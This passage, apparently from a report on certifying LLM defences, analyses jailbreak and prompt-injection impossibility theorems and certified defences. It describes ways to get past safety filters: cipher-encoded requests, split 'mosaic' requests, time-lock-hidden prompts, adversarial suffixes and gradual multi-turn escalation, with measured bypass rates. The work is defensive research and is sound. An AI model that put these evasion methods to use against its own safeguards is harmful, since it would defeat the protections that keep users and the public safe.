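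### False content, wrong permissions and hostile users

For tasks that fit the restrictions, developers can design out much of prompt injection, although they do it in the system and not in the model. A certificate could state that no outside text can add an action to the user's plan, but several kinds of harm would still be possible.

Like a parameterised query, CaMeL doesn't check whether the data are true. If the calendar contains a false appointment, the assistant will report it to the user's boss. This matters more for an agent than for a library catalogue, because people ask an agent to make decisions based on what it reads. A fake review can influence a hotel booking without containing any instruction.

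The permissions may be wrong, and the interpreter will enforce them anyway. Somebody has to write the rules for each tool and keep them up to date, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that a large company may have hundreds of tools with inconsistent rules. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still hasn't fully figured out the permission system of Amazon's cloud service.

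Users also approve things they shouldn't, as most of the testers in Anthropic's study did. Frequent approval requests make this worse because people start to click "yes" automatically. Willison notes that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when jet-lagged. CaMeL's approval requests are at least specific, such as about one unfamiliar address, and the system can skip them when the data come from a trusted source.

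Finally, CaMeL assumes that the user's request is trustworthy. A user can break this assumption by accident, by pasting in text from an attacker's website, which then reaches the planner as part of the request. In a jailbreak, the user breaks it on purpose. Limits on tools and data still apply to a hostile user, so a customer can't use a shop's assistant to read another customer's orders if the assistant has no access to them. But someone who wants instructions for a weapon needs only an answer, and separating instructions from data doesn't prevent that, because the harmful request is the user's own instruction.

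## Do mathematical proofs show that perfect defence is impossible?

A defence against jailbreaks therefore has to judge the content of requests and answers. Since 2023, researchers have published several proofs that no such defence can be perfect. Most of the proofs are valid, but most define a perfect defence as one that stops every attack and also lets every legitimate request through. An absolute certificate requires only that no attack succeeds.

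The theorems need the second condition in some form, because nobody can jailbreak a system that refuses everything. So a quick way to test an impossibility proof is to look for where it assumes that the system is useful. The proof may also not apply to real prompts, which have a maximum length and consist of discrete tokens. A proof that a successful attack exists may not help anyone find the attack or show that it would do harm.

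### Programs that no filter can judge

Suppose an LLM writes programs, and a filter reads each one and decides whether it may run. The only rule is that a program must never delete the user's files. If someone claimed to have a filter that always decides correctly, a critic could write a program with these steps:

1. Run the filter on this program's own code.
2. If the filter allows the program, delete the files.
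3. If the filter blocks the program, stop.

This program deletes the files if the filter allows it and is harmless if the filter blocks it, so the filter is wrong in both cases.

Computer scientists call a question undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can predict, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every question about what programs compute, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to language models. LLMs read and write programs, so a filter that had to recognise every program with forbidden behaviour would face an undecidable problem.

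Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, assume that the model can produce any finite text. They show that a perfect filter, which stops all forbidden outputs and lets all permitted ones through, is possible for decidable policies and for no others. A policy is decidable if some program can always determine whether an output is permitted, and a perfect filter would be such a program. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes, because a finite number could be fixed with a list of corrections, giving a perfect filter. A ban on certain phrases is decidable, but bans on all false statements of arithmetic and on programs that ever perform a certain action are not.

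The usefulness assumption here is that the filter passes every permitted output, and the difficulty disappears without it. A cautious filter can block the critic's program, in which case the user loses a harmless program but no files. Undecidability therefore doesn't rule out an absolute certificate. A filter that lets nothing forbidden through must block infinitely many permitted outputs, but the theorem doesn't show whether losing them would matter to users.

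Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, examines which programs a cautious filter can still approve. If a program performs a forbidden action, anyone who watches it for long enough can confirm this, but no set of machine-checkable rules can certify every program that never performs one. One example program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Such programs seem to be unusual. After simulations with 2.2 million random programs and some deliberately awkward ones, Pérez-Acle called the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical". It also remains possible to prove properties of a particular program, as Claude did for 123 software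 libraries.

Length limits change the result. If outputs can't exceed a certain length, there are only finitely many forbidden ones, so a perfect filter exists for any precisely defined policy. It could be a table with the right verdict for every text. For texts of fifty tokens the table would need about 10^250 entries, so nobody could build it, and Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy no general method can produce the perfect filter given the length limit. Defenders, like attackers, may therefore be unable to find what they want even though it exists. A time limit helps in a similar way. A checker can run each program until time is up, but Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct needs almost the full time for some programs.

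It is also unclear whether these theorems apply to harmful text. A policy can be proved undecidable only if it defines precisely which texts it forbids, and nobody has done that for "Don't help anyone build a weapon". Amer and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether a message will lead a reader to a harmful action, but they assume a reader that carries out any program in the message exactly, with unlimited time and memory. They point out that this is not a theorem about persuading people.

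They also prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a rule that names the forbidden actions, provided it can observe and stop every action. In the example, ordinary software that blocks the delete command protects the files from every program, including the critic's. Such software can also prevent an email assistant from writing to unapproved addresses. But if the forbidden action is showing somebody a harmful text, the monitor has to determine whether the text is harmful, which is the original problem. Undecidability is therefore a bigger obstacle to certifying a system against jailbreaks than against the unauthorised actions that CaMeL blocks.

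A filter can make infinitely many mistakes and still have a low error rate. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. The filter stores the correct verdicts for a long list of common outputs and blocks everything else. But attackers don't follow the usual pattern. If a share *α* of all uses comes from attackers, who succeed with probability *σ* and cause a loss of at least *λ* each time they succeed, the expected loss per use is at least *α* × *σ* × *λ*. With one attacker in 10,000 uses, a 50% success rate and a loss of $1 million, that is $50 per use, even if the filter almost never errs with ordinary users.

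### Encoded answers and split requests

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that undecidability does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, so they prove a second theorem for outputs of limited length. The theorem assumes that the model will translate its answer into any reversible code the user chooses, and that the filter sees only the translated answer. A forbidden text should stay forbidden in code if the user can decode it. But for every permitted text, some code turns a forbidden text into it. Because the filter has no information about which codes the user has, it can't safely permit any output and must block all outputs or none.

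The theorem passes the usefulness test, since a filter that blocks everything satisfies it. Its weak point is that it allows any code, including one that turns a bomb recipe into "Good morning". A user who can decode that greeting already has the recipe in the code book, so the model has revealed nothing. The realistic threat is an ordinary cipher with a short rule, which a model can apply to text the user has never seen. A filter that also reads the request may notice the instruction to use a cipher, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the strict result doesn't cover such filters.

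They also examine split-up requests, which they call mosaic prompts and which need no cipher. For example, ransomware, which keeps a victim's files encrypted until the victim pays, consists of functions that each have legitimate uses. A user could ask for the functions in separate conversations and then combine them.

Even a system that may only answer "yes" or "no" can reveal any text one bit at a time, if the model will work out the forbidden text and answer questions about its bits. A text of 1,000 characters, at eight bits each, would take 8,000 questions, which a provider that monitors its users would probably notice.

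Mosaic prompts also require the user to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. For a certifier, this is still one of the most practical results in this literature, because it doesn't depend on endless texts or a lucky prompt, and it holds even if the rule for each answer is perfectly precise. Certifiers should not present a certificate for single answers as covering what a user can learn from many. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and borrow methods such as access control.

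### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Companies usually guard a large model with a much smaller filter, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that an attacker can sometimes exploit this difference in size.

Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, a message that anyone can open, but only after a long calculation. The maker multiplies two secret prime numbers *p* and *q* to get *n*, and picks a starting number *r*. The solution is

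*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

The solver squares *r*, keeps the remainder after division by *n*, and repeats this *t* times. Cryptographers believe there is no shortcut without the primes, even with many computers. The maker, who knows the primes, can shorten the calculation by first replacing the exponent 2^*t* with its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

For example, with *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver has to work through 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. The maker notes that 2^10 = 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculates 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use very large primes and a much larger *t*.

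In the proof, the attacker encrypts a forbidden request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. Text generators use random digits to choose words, so the attacker uses these digits to generate an innocent-looking prompt. The filter could distinguish it from an innocent prompt only by solving the puzzle, which takes longer than the filter is allowed to run. The model has enough time to recover the digits from the words, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and answer it.

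The theorem covers any filter that runs much faster than the model and accepts innocent prompts (the usefulness assumption). It also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe. A length limit does not avoid the result, because the argument depends on computing time. But the theorem shows only that *some* LLM behaves like this, and Ball and colleagues design that LLM for the purpose. An ordinary model asked for a poem does not search the wording of the request for hidden digits.

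Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter should work for every model, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good argument against a company that sells one filter for all models, or a regulator who wants to rely on one, but it is much weaker against a certificate for a particular model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* therefore explains the idea well, but its title is too strong.

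Simpler versions of the attack work on ordinary models. Quanta Magazine reports that Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues disguised forbidden requests with a letter-substitution cipher. The filters of Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let the requests through, and the models decoded and answered them. Ball and colleagues tested two small filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of them in plain text and 88% in a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. ShieldGemma let through 79% in plain text and 92% in the cipher. These figures count the prompts that got past the filters, whether or not a model then gave a harmful answer. A developer can train a filter to recognise simple ciphers, but not to solve a time-lock puzzle early.

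The theorem does not cover a filter with as much computing time as the model, or a monitor that reads the model's activations after the model has decoded the request. Neither is guaranteed to work. Ball and colleagues also cover filters that reword prompts before passing them on, but they assume that the hidden digits survive the rewording. Methods for hiding a signal in text can survive only some kinds of edit.

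Their separate result on output filters holds even for filters that have more computing time than the model. The model hides a puzzle in its answer, and a "harmfulness measure" solves the puzzle to determine how harmful the answer is. The measure represents the answer's eventual effects on the world, and neither the filter nor the model has access to it.

The proof depends mainly on this assumption. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build if harm is easy to recognise. They are concerned with harm that is harder to spot, such as a complex business plan that quietly leads a company to exclude certain customers. A recipe for a weapon, by contrast, is useful only to a reader who can understand it, and a filter could in principle understand it too. In the proof, opening the puzzle takes exponentially longer than running the model, so a human reader couldn't open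 it either.

### Gödel's theorem and the NIST announcement

On 9 June 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. According to the announcement, the proof implies that for every AI system, there is a prompt that can make it break its rules, even if nobody has found it yet. If the proof holds, no AI system with guardrails could be certified as completely safe from such prompts.

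The argument is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), which *IEEE Security & Privacy* published in May 2026. It builds on Kurt Gödel's discovery that no fixed, consistent set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic. Vassilev uses a version by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the shortest program that can print a given text. A short program can print a million zeros, but printing a million random digits takes a long program that more or less contains the digits.

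Chaitin proved that, for a large enough number *n*, a fixed proof checker can never verify that any particular text needs a program longer than *n* bits to print it. If it could, a small program could search through all possible proofs, find the first one showing that some text needs a program longer than *n* bits, and print that text. This program consists of the checker, a few fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. For large *n*, the program is shorter than *n* bits, which contradicts the proof that no program that short can print the text.

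Vassilev applies this to the set of prompts that a policy blocks. For some prompt *x* in the set, the checker can't verify the true statement "every algorithm that outputs *x* is longer than *n*". The paper then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

The conclusion doesn't follow. The unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not about whether *x* is harmful or gets past the guardrails. In fact *x* doesn't get past them, because it comes from the set of prompts that the policy blocks.

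The proof also fails the usefulness test. Each step still works for a policy that blocks every prompt, and there is still a blocked prompt for which the checker can't verify the statement. But nobody can jailbreak a system with that policy, so the theorem can't imply that every system has a jailbreak.

The paper's second theorem covers prompts of limited length and has two cases. In one case, each blocked prompt can be printed by some short program, so the statement is false for all of them. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied here because the checker can't verify a false statement, but being unable to do that is hardly a limitation of the checker.

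In the other case, Chaitin's argument works only if the search program, which contains the checker, is shorter than *n* bits. If the checker is an AI classifier with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, *n* must be above 128 billion. A prompt of a million tokens, at four characters per token, has only about 32 million bits. A program that contains the prompt can print it, so no prompt of that size needs a program of 128 billion bits, and the argument doesn't apply to it.

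The claim in the NIST announcement may well be true of current systems. The evidence for it is the long record of successful attacks, and the proof adds nothing to that evidence. The same record is enough to support NIST's practical advice, which includes constantly searching for new attacks and making them too expensive to carry out. A certifier should not cite the proof to show that certification is impossible.

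### The Defense Trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a wrapper, a defence that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. Every prompt *x* has a danger score *f*(*x*), and prompts with a score below a limit *τ* count as safe. No wrapper *D* can have all of these properties:

- Continuity: similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- Utility preservation: *D* leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
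- Completeness: every prompt scores below *τ* after *D* has rewritten it.

The simplest case has one dimension. Prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, the danger of a prompt is the number itself, and the limit is 0.5. Utility preservation means that *D*(*x*) = *x* for every *x* below 0.5, so *D*(0.49) = 0.49, *D*(0.499) = 0.499, and so on. A continuous function can't jump, so its value at 0.5 must be the number that these values approach:

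*D*(0.5) = lim *D*(*x*) = lim *x* = 0.5, as *x* approaches 0.5 from below

The wrapper therefore leaves 0.5 unchanged. The danger at that point is not below 0.5, so the wrapper isn't complete. The general proof uses the same idea for any connected space (one that is all in one piece). The proof checker Lean has verified the theory, so the mathematics is correct.

In one dimension the consequences are tiny. The wrapper *D*(*x*) = min(*x*, 0.5) is continuous, changes no safe prompt and never lets the danger rise above 0.5. It fails only because the danger must stay strictly below 0.5. To stay below the limit, a developer can use min(*x*, 0.49), which slightly alters the few safe prompts between 0.49 and 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt exactly at the limit may be harmless, for instance if the model politely refuses it.

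They also have a stronger theorem, in which a whole region of prompts stays above the limit. It requires that

*G* > *ℓ*(*K* + 1)

where *G* is how steeply the danger rises at the boundary, *K* limits how far the wrapper can stretch the distance between two prompts, and *ℓ* is the fastest rate at which the danger changes between a prompt and its rewrite. The condition holds if the danger rises steeply but the wrapper moves prompts in directions that hardly reduce it. In the one-dimensional example, *G* and *ℓ* are both 1, so it never holds.

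Bhatt and colleagues tested this on a grid of prompt styles for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model. To meet the condition, they built a wrapper that moved prompts at 89.5 degrees, almost a right angle, to the direction in which danger falls fastest. The theorem predicted that three of the grid's 82 cells would stay unsafe, and those three did, along with 65 others. A different wrapper, which could jump up to eight cells towards safety, left no cell above the limit. That wrapper isn't continuous, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

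Most real filters aren't continuous either. A filter that refuses a request jumps from a full answer to none. In one dimension, a filter that passes everything below 0.5 and replaces everything else with 0 is both complete and utility-preserving. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorems don't cover discontinuous filters, safety training, output filters or human review.

Text is discrete, with nothing halfway between two tokens. Bhatt and colleagues therefore draw a continuous surface through the scores of actual prompts, but the boundary point that their proof guarantees may lie between prompts, where there is no text to send. They also prove that, for finite sets of prompts, a wrapper that is complete and preserves utility must give two different prompts the same rewrite. This can be intended, as when a filter is designed to replace every dangerous prompt with the same harmless one.

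### Two theorems about the model itself

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, 2023) gives an early result for models without any filter. It proves, within a particular mathematical framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompts can trigger it, with a probability that increases with the prompt's length. Safety training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it would therefore leave the model open to attack.

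A standard LLM easily meets the "any chance" condition, because the last step of its calculation gives every token a probability above zero. Every possible reply therefore has some probability, even if it is extremely small, so a certificate should set a threshold, such as one in a trillion, rather than demand a probability of exactly zero. A model that can only refuse has no chance of giving a harmful reply, but it isn't useful. In practice, the prompt that Wolf's theorem requires may be longer than the model can read, and a filter around the model may block that prompt.

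Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, study tiny changes to the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network. They call such a change a refusal-escape direction if it moves the model from refusing towards answering while the model still represents the request as harmful. They prove that if removing all these directions requires something different from the model's inner parts than answering harmless requests well does, no setting of the weights can do both exactly. The proof relies on the fact that if two very smooth functions agree throughout one region, they agree everywhere in the connected space around it. Removing the directions for harmful requests therefore also determines how the model treats harmless ones.

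This is a valid conditional result, but it doesn't prove that every model has a jailbreak. Chen and colleagues assume the conflict and don't prove it for any actual model. The result also depends on the word "exactly". No polynomial is exactly 0 between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and exactly 1 between *x* = 2 and *x* = 3, but some polynomials come within a billionth of both. A model might likewise come close enough for practical purposes. Also, a tiny change to a token's numbers usually doesn't correspond to any text an attacker could type. The work is more useful as a study of how jailbreaks happen. In experiments with five models, Chen and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks mostly shifted the models along these directions.

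### Attacks that exist and attacks that people can find

Every account with a password can be broken into by someone who guesses the password. Encryption can likewise be broken by guessing the key. A typical key has 128 bits, and an attacker who tried a trillion keys per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all. Cryptographers claim only that finding the key takes more computation than any attacker could do, usually on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. A certificate stating that no successful attack exists would be false for nearly every system that people now consider secure.

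For jailbreaks, nobody can yet calculate the effort this way. Someone who guesses 127 of the 128 bits correctly gets the same error message as someone who guesses none, but an attacker whose jailbreak partly works can see what to improve. The length of the shortest jailbreak is not a reliable measure of effort either, since people can often guess a sensible sentence much faster than a random string of the same length.

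The theorems differ in how much they would help an attacker. Anyone with a filter's code can write the critic's program, but a cautious filter will block it. Ball and colleagues provide a fast way to generate attacks, though only on the model they designed. A mosaic prompt requires no search, just a user who knows which parts to ask for. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a boundary point exists, but an attacker would still have to find a real prompt near it and get harmful output from the model.

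The table lists what each result excludes.

| Result | Certificates it excludes | Certificates it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidability (Glukhov and colleagues, Amer and colleagues, Pérez-Acle) | Bounded: one filter makes no mistake in either direction, for an undecidable policy and outputs of any length | Absolute, if the filter may block harmless outputs; bounded, for listed actions or particular programs; statistical |
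| Encoded answers (Glukhov and colleagues) | Bounded: a filter that sees only outputs stops all forbidden content, whatever code the user chooses | Bounded, for actions, exact rules about wording, or filters that also read the request; statistical |
| Mosaic prompts (Glukhov and colleagues) | Absolute or bounded: checking answers one at a time keeps forbidden knowledge from a user who can combine them | Bounded, for single answers or for actions; statistical, for a stated set of attacks |
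| Weak input filters (Ball and colleagues) | Bounded: one fast outside filter protects every possible model | All three kinds, for a particular model |
| Output filters (Ball and colleagues) | Bounded: an outside filter catches harm that is too hard for it to compute, for every possible model | Bounded, for harm that a filter can recognise; statistical, where testers can measure the harm |
| Gödel argument (Vassilev) | None that concerns jailbreaks | All three kinds |
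| Defense Trilemma (Bhatt and colleagues) | Bounded: a continuous wrapper leaves all safe prompts unchanged and keeps every score strictly below the limit | All three kinds, for systems that refuse, allow a small margin or use other defences |
| Long prompts (Wolf) | Absolute: within the framework, no prompt of any length can trigger a behaviour that training has only made rarer | Bounded, for prompts of limited length or for a system with filters; statistical |
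| Refusal-escape directions (Chen and colleagues) | Bounded: training has removed every such direction exactly, if this conflicts with good answers to harmless requests | All three kinds, for attacks made of actual text |

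## Which narrower guarantees can be proved for a model?

Most of the impossibility theorems do not rule out bounded certificates. Software around a model can support such a certificate for an agent's actions. Since 2023, researchers have also published proofs about which requests a model or its filter will refuse. Most of these proofs apply only when the attacker changes no more than a limited amount of a forbidden request.

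### Erasing the attacker's words

In 2023, attackers learned to search automatically for nonsense strings that made a model answer a forbidden request when appended to the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence against this attack called erase-and-check. It deletes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on the full prompt and each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

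Suppose a filter must block requests for swearing lessons, every word is one token, and the defence deletes up to two tokens. An attacker has discovered that adding "lamp seven" to a request gets it past the filter.

| Text checked | Filter's verdict |
|---|---|
| Teach me to swear lamp seven | allowed |
| Teach me to swear lamp | allowed |
| Teach me to swear | flagged |

The third check gives the attacker away, and it would do so for any other two words. If the defence deletes up to *d* tokens and the suffix is no longer than that, one of the remainders is always the original request. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^100 possible suffixes of 20 tokens, and 21 checks cover all of them. For a request *P* and any suffix *s* of at most *d* tokens,

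Pr[erase-and-check flags *P* + *s*] ≥ Pr[the filter flags *P*]

The team could therefore calculate the guarantee by running the filter on plain harmful requests, without any attacks. Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of 520 such requests, so the certified detection rate for suffixes of up to 20 tokens is also 92%. At that setting, erase-and-check let through 97% of safe prompts. A small classifier trained for the job did better on smaller test sets, detecting 100% of harmful prompts and letting through 98% of safe ones. Without the erasing, the same classifier missed every harmful prompt that carried an optimised 20-token suffix, so the procedure adds a lot of protection against this attack.

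The inequality also implies that the defence inherits the filter's errors. It guarantees nothing for the 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed even without a suffix. The extra checks can also cause false alarms. For example, the defence rejects "Teach me to swear less" because deleting the last word leaves a forbidden request.

If the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, the defence has to try more deletions. These are the numbers for a prompt that is 100 tokens long when it arrives, with up to 20 added tokens (or up to 20 in each block):

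| Where the attacker may add tokens | Texts to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| In two blocks anywhere | over a million |
| Scattered anywhere | about 7 × 10^20 |

Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to cover just six scattered tokens, even with the small classifier.

### Voting over scrambled copies

SmoothLLM, another defence from 2023, relies on the fact that machine-made suffixes often stop working when a few characters change. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters in each at random, and sends all the copies to the model. If most of the replies are harmful, the user gets one of those, and otherwise one of the others, normally a refusal.

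The original guarantee assumes that a suffix is "*k*-unstable", meaning the attack always fails once at least *k* of the suffix's characters have changed. It is then easy to calculate how often a randomly altered copy contains that many changes. But the defender has to make this assumption about an attack they haven't seen.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two small models from 2023 and found that attacks faded gradually. For one type of attack on Llama 2, the success rate after *k* changes was about

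0.292 × e^(−0.376*k*) + 0.013

Because this curve never reaches zero, they replaced the assumption with a probabilistic one, "(*k*, ε)-unstable", which means that after at least *k* changes, the attack succeeds with probability at most ε.

In the worked example, ε is 5%, which the curve reaches by *k* = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, including a 100-character suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy. About 98% of copies then have at least six changes in the suffix, so each copy is safe with a probability of at least 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. The attacker needs six of the ten copies to fail, which happens about twice in 100,000 attempts. The defense's success rate is therefore far above the example's 95% target.

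The weak point is the 5%, which is an average over the measured attacks. The average would be the same if one suffix in twenty survived every change and the other nineteen survived none. The vote would then always fail against that suffix, and an attacker would look for it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Scrambling letters is less likely to stop an attack in ordinary language, because a model can still read "Taech me to swaer".

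*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, by Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), adds a repair step that turns the scrambled copies back into normal text, for example by correcting the spelling or paraphrasing. Its theorem applies to voting defences in general. For the vote to refuse with a probability of at least 1 − ε, it is enough that the model refuses each of the *N* copies with a probability of at least

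1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2*N*)

For ε = 5%, this is 89% with ten copies and 62% with a hundred. So voting can turn a modest tendency to refuse into a reliable one, but if the model refuses fewer than half the copies, extra copies make the result worse. Nobody knows the refusal rate for a new attack in advance, so the theorem is weaker than the word "guaranteed" in the title implies.

### Hiding tokens from the filter

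A stricter kind of proof needs no assumption about how fragile the attack is. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyse a filter that reads many copies of a prompt, each with a random selection of tokens hidden. Suppose the defence hides each token with probability *β* and the attacker has changed *d* tokens. In a share *β*^*d* of the copies, all the changed tokens are hidden, and the filter sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. Therefore

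share flagged after the attack ≥ share flagged before − (1 − *β*^*d*)

One defence makes many copies of a prompt, hides a random set of tokens in each, and rejects the prompt if a filter flags at least half the copies. Suppose the filter flags every copy of some harmful request. If each copy hides 90% of the tokens, the guarantee holds when an attacker changes up to six tokens, because about 53% of the copies (0.9^6) hide all six. But the filter then has to recognise the request from a tenth of its tokens. If each copy hides only half the tokens, the guarantee covers just one changed token.

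The experiments replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them, and produced similarly small certificates. On a standard set of harmful requests, a filter based on GPT-4o was certified against an average of 2.02 changed tokens. A filter based on Llama 3 reached 6.41 when the attacker could only change tokens in a reserved area at the end.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger guarantees. It assumes the attacker can change a limited number of tokens in the user's text but not the template around it. In the recommended setting, the model receives 70% of the user's tokens, and the reported guarantee against one type of attack covers an average of 14.6 changed tokens.

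The certificate claimed for the recommended setting can't be right, because a single changed token is visible in 70% of the copies and, in the worst case, flips the verdict on all of those, which is a majority. The theorem mistakenly states a weaker condition than its proof derives. Under the proof's condition, the recommended setting doesn't certify even one changed token. Showing only 10% of the tokens would allow a valid certificate for about six changed tokens, but the model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test would fall from 67.9% to 34.2%, where guessing would give 25%.

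### Small edits and complete rewrites

Even a correct certificate of this kind depends on the number of tokens changed, which is the wrong measure of whether a prompt is still harmful. "Teach me to sew" differs from "Teach me to swear" by one token, so a filter certified to flag the second despite any one-token change must also flag the first. In a longer prompt, more tokens can change without affecting the meaning, but there is still a limit. Chen, Wei and colleagues note that a 20-token suffix can turn a harmful request into a harmless one by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger.

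Attackers can replace every word of a prompt. A request for a scene with a swearing sailor shares almost no words with "Teach me to swear", so a guarantee limited to two, six or even twenty changed tokens doesn't cover it. Kumar and colleagues left changes to the harmful request itself to future work, and later certificates that count changed tokens allow only a few changes.

A certificate against rewriting would have to cover every wording of the same request. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) looked for such a set of texts in the numbers a filter computes internally, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. They trained three filters to detect toxic text, ran 10,000 toxic examples through each, and recorded the list of numbers the filter computed for each example just before its verdict. They then drew boxes around these lists, each box defined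 by a lowest and highest value in each direction.

The last step of such a filter multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. The lowest total in a box is therefore always at a corner, which a computer can find immediately. If that total is above the threshold, the filter flags every text whose numbers fall inside the box, however the attacker worded it.

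None of the filters passed, because every arrangement of boxes contained a point that the filter would let through. This doesn't prove that a successful attack exists, since nobody can translate such a point back into a prompt, and perhaps no prompt produces it. A pass wouldn't have ruled out attacks either, because a new wording can land outside the boxes. For the largest filter, based on Llama 3.1, a single box contained only 23% of held-out toxic examples.

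### From single prompts to conversations

Attackers can also spread a request over several messages. If a model stays safe in each turn with probability at least *p*, whatever happened in earlier turns, it stays safe for *k* turns with probability at least *p*^*k*. A guarantee of 95% per turn therefore falls to about 60% over ten turns. Liu, Chong and colleagues get somewhat better bounds in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) by sorting conversations into groups and treating turns within a group separately from moves between groups.

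The paper's best result is for GPT-4o, with a lower bound of 55% on the share of five-turn attacks that fail and 32% for ten-turn attacks. Even with this certificate, almost half of five-turn attacks might succeed. The theorem also requires worst-case values, but the inputs to the formula are estimates from samples.

The threat model is narrower still, because the attacker in the experiments could change at most five characters of each message. Multi-turn attacks don't usually work that way. In the Crescendo attack, for example, the attacker starts with harmless questions and moves step by step towards the forbidden one. GPT-4o stayed safe in 78% of five-turn tests with attacks of this type, which is above the certified figure, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee doesn't cover such attacks.

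In *Quantifying Risks in Multi-turn Conversation with Large Language Models*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) dropped the limit on edits. They expect every LLM to give a catastrophic answer somewhere in a large enough space of conversations, so they produce a statistical certificate that estimates how often this happens.

They started from 68 harmful goals in two areas, cybercrime and chemical or biological weapons. For each goal they had LLMs write related but less harmful questions, kept 100, and linked the ones with similar meanings. They then drew conversations in four ways:

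- random questions, some with a known jailbreak text in front
- a chain of linked questions
- a chain that ends close to the harmful goal
- an adaptive chain, which tends to move towards the goal when the model answers and away from it when the model refuses

For each goal and method, they ran 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the answers, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harmful conversations. The intervals below are medians across the goals.

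| Model | Area and method | Rate of harmful conversations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Cybercrime, random with jailbreak texts | 72.1% to 93.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cybercrime, adaptive | 19.5% to 46.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Chemical and biological, all four methods | 0.1% to 10.6% |

These models date from 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones. The most striking results are lower bounds on harm, which certify that a model is dangerous. If the judge's labels are right, anyone who samples cybercrime conversations in the same way will typically get harmful help from DeepSeek-R1 most of the time. A more skilled attacker can do at least as well, since they can copy the method.

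A safety certificate needs the upper bound, but Claude Sonnet 4's upper bound of 10.6% applies only to attackers who draw their conversations by one of these methods. Someone with better questions may succeed more often. The bound is also high. At that rate, an attacker who held 20 independent conversations would have an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

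## What can testing show, and what can it not?

The proofs available for models cover only small changes to a prompt, so most of the evidence about jailbreaks and prompt injection comes from testers who attack a system and count how often they succeed. A run of failed attacks can support a statistical certificate, but its value depends on how the testers chose their attacks.

### The arithmetic of failed attacks

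The email assistant's statistical certificate rested on 299 failed attacks and a limit of 1%. The same calculation works for any number *n* of independent attempts that each have the same chance *p* of success. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which the chance that all of them fail drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3, and statisticians call this the rule of three. So 3,000 attempts without a success support a claim of "under 0.1%", and "under one in a million" takes about three million. One success among 300 attempts raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%, and three raise it to about 2.6%.

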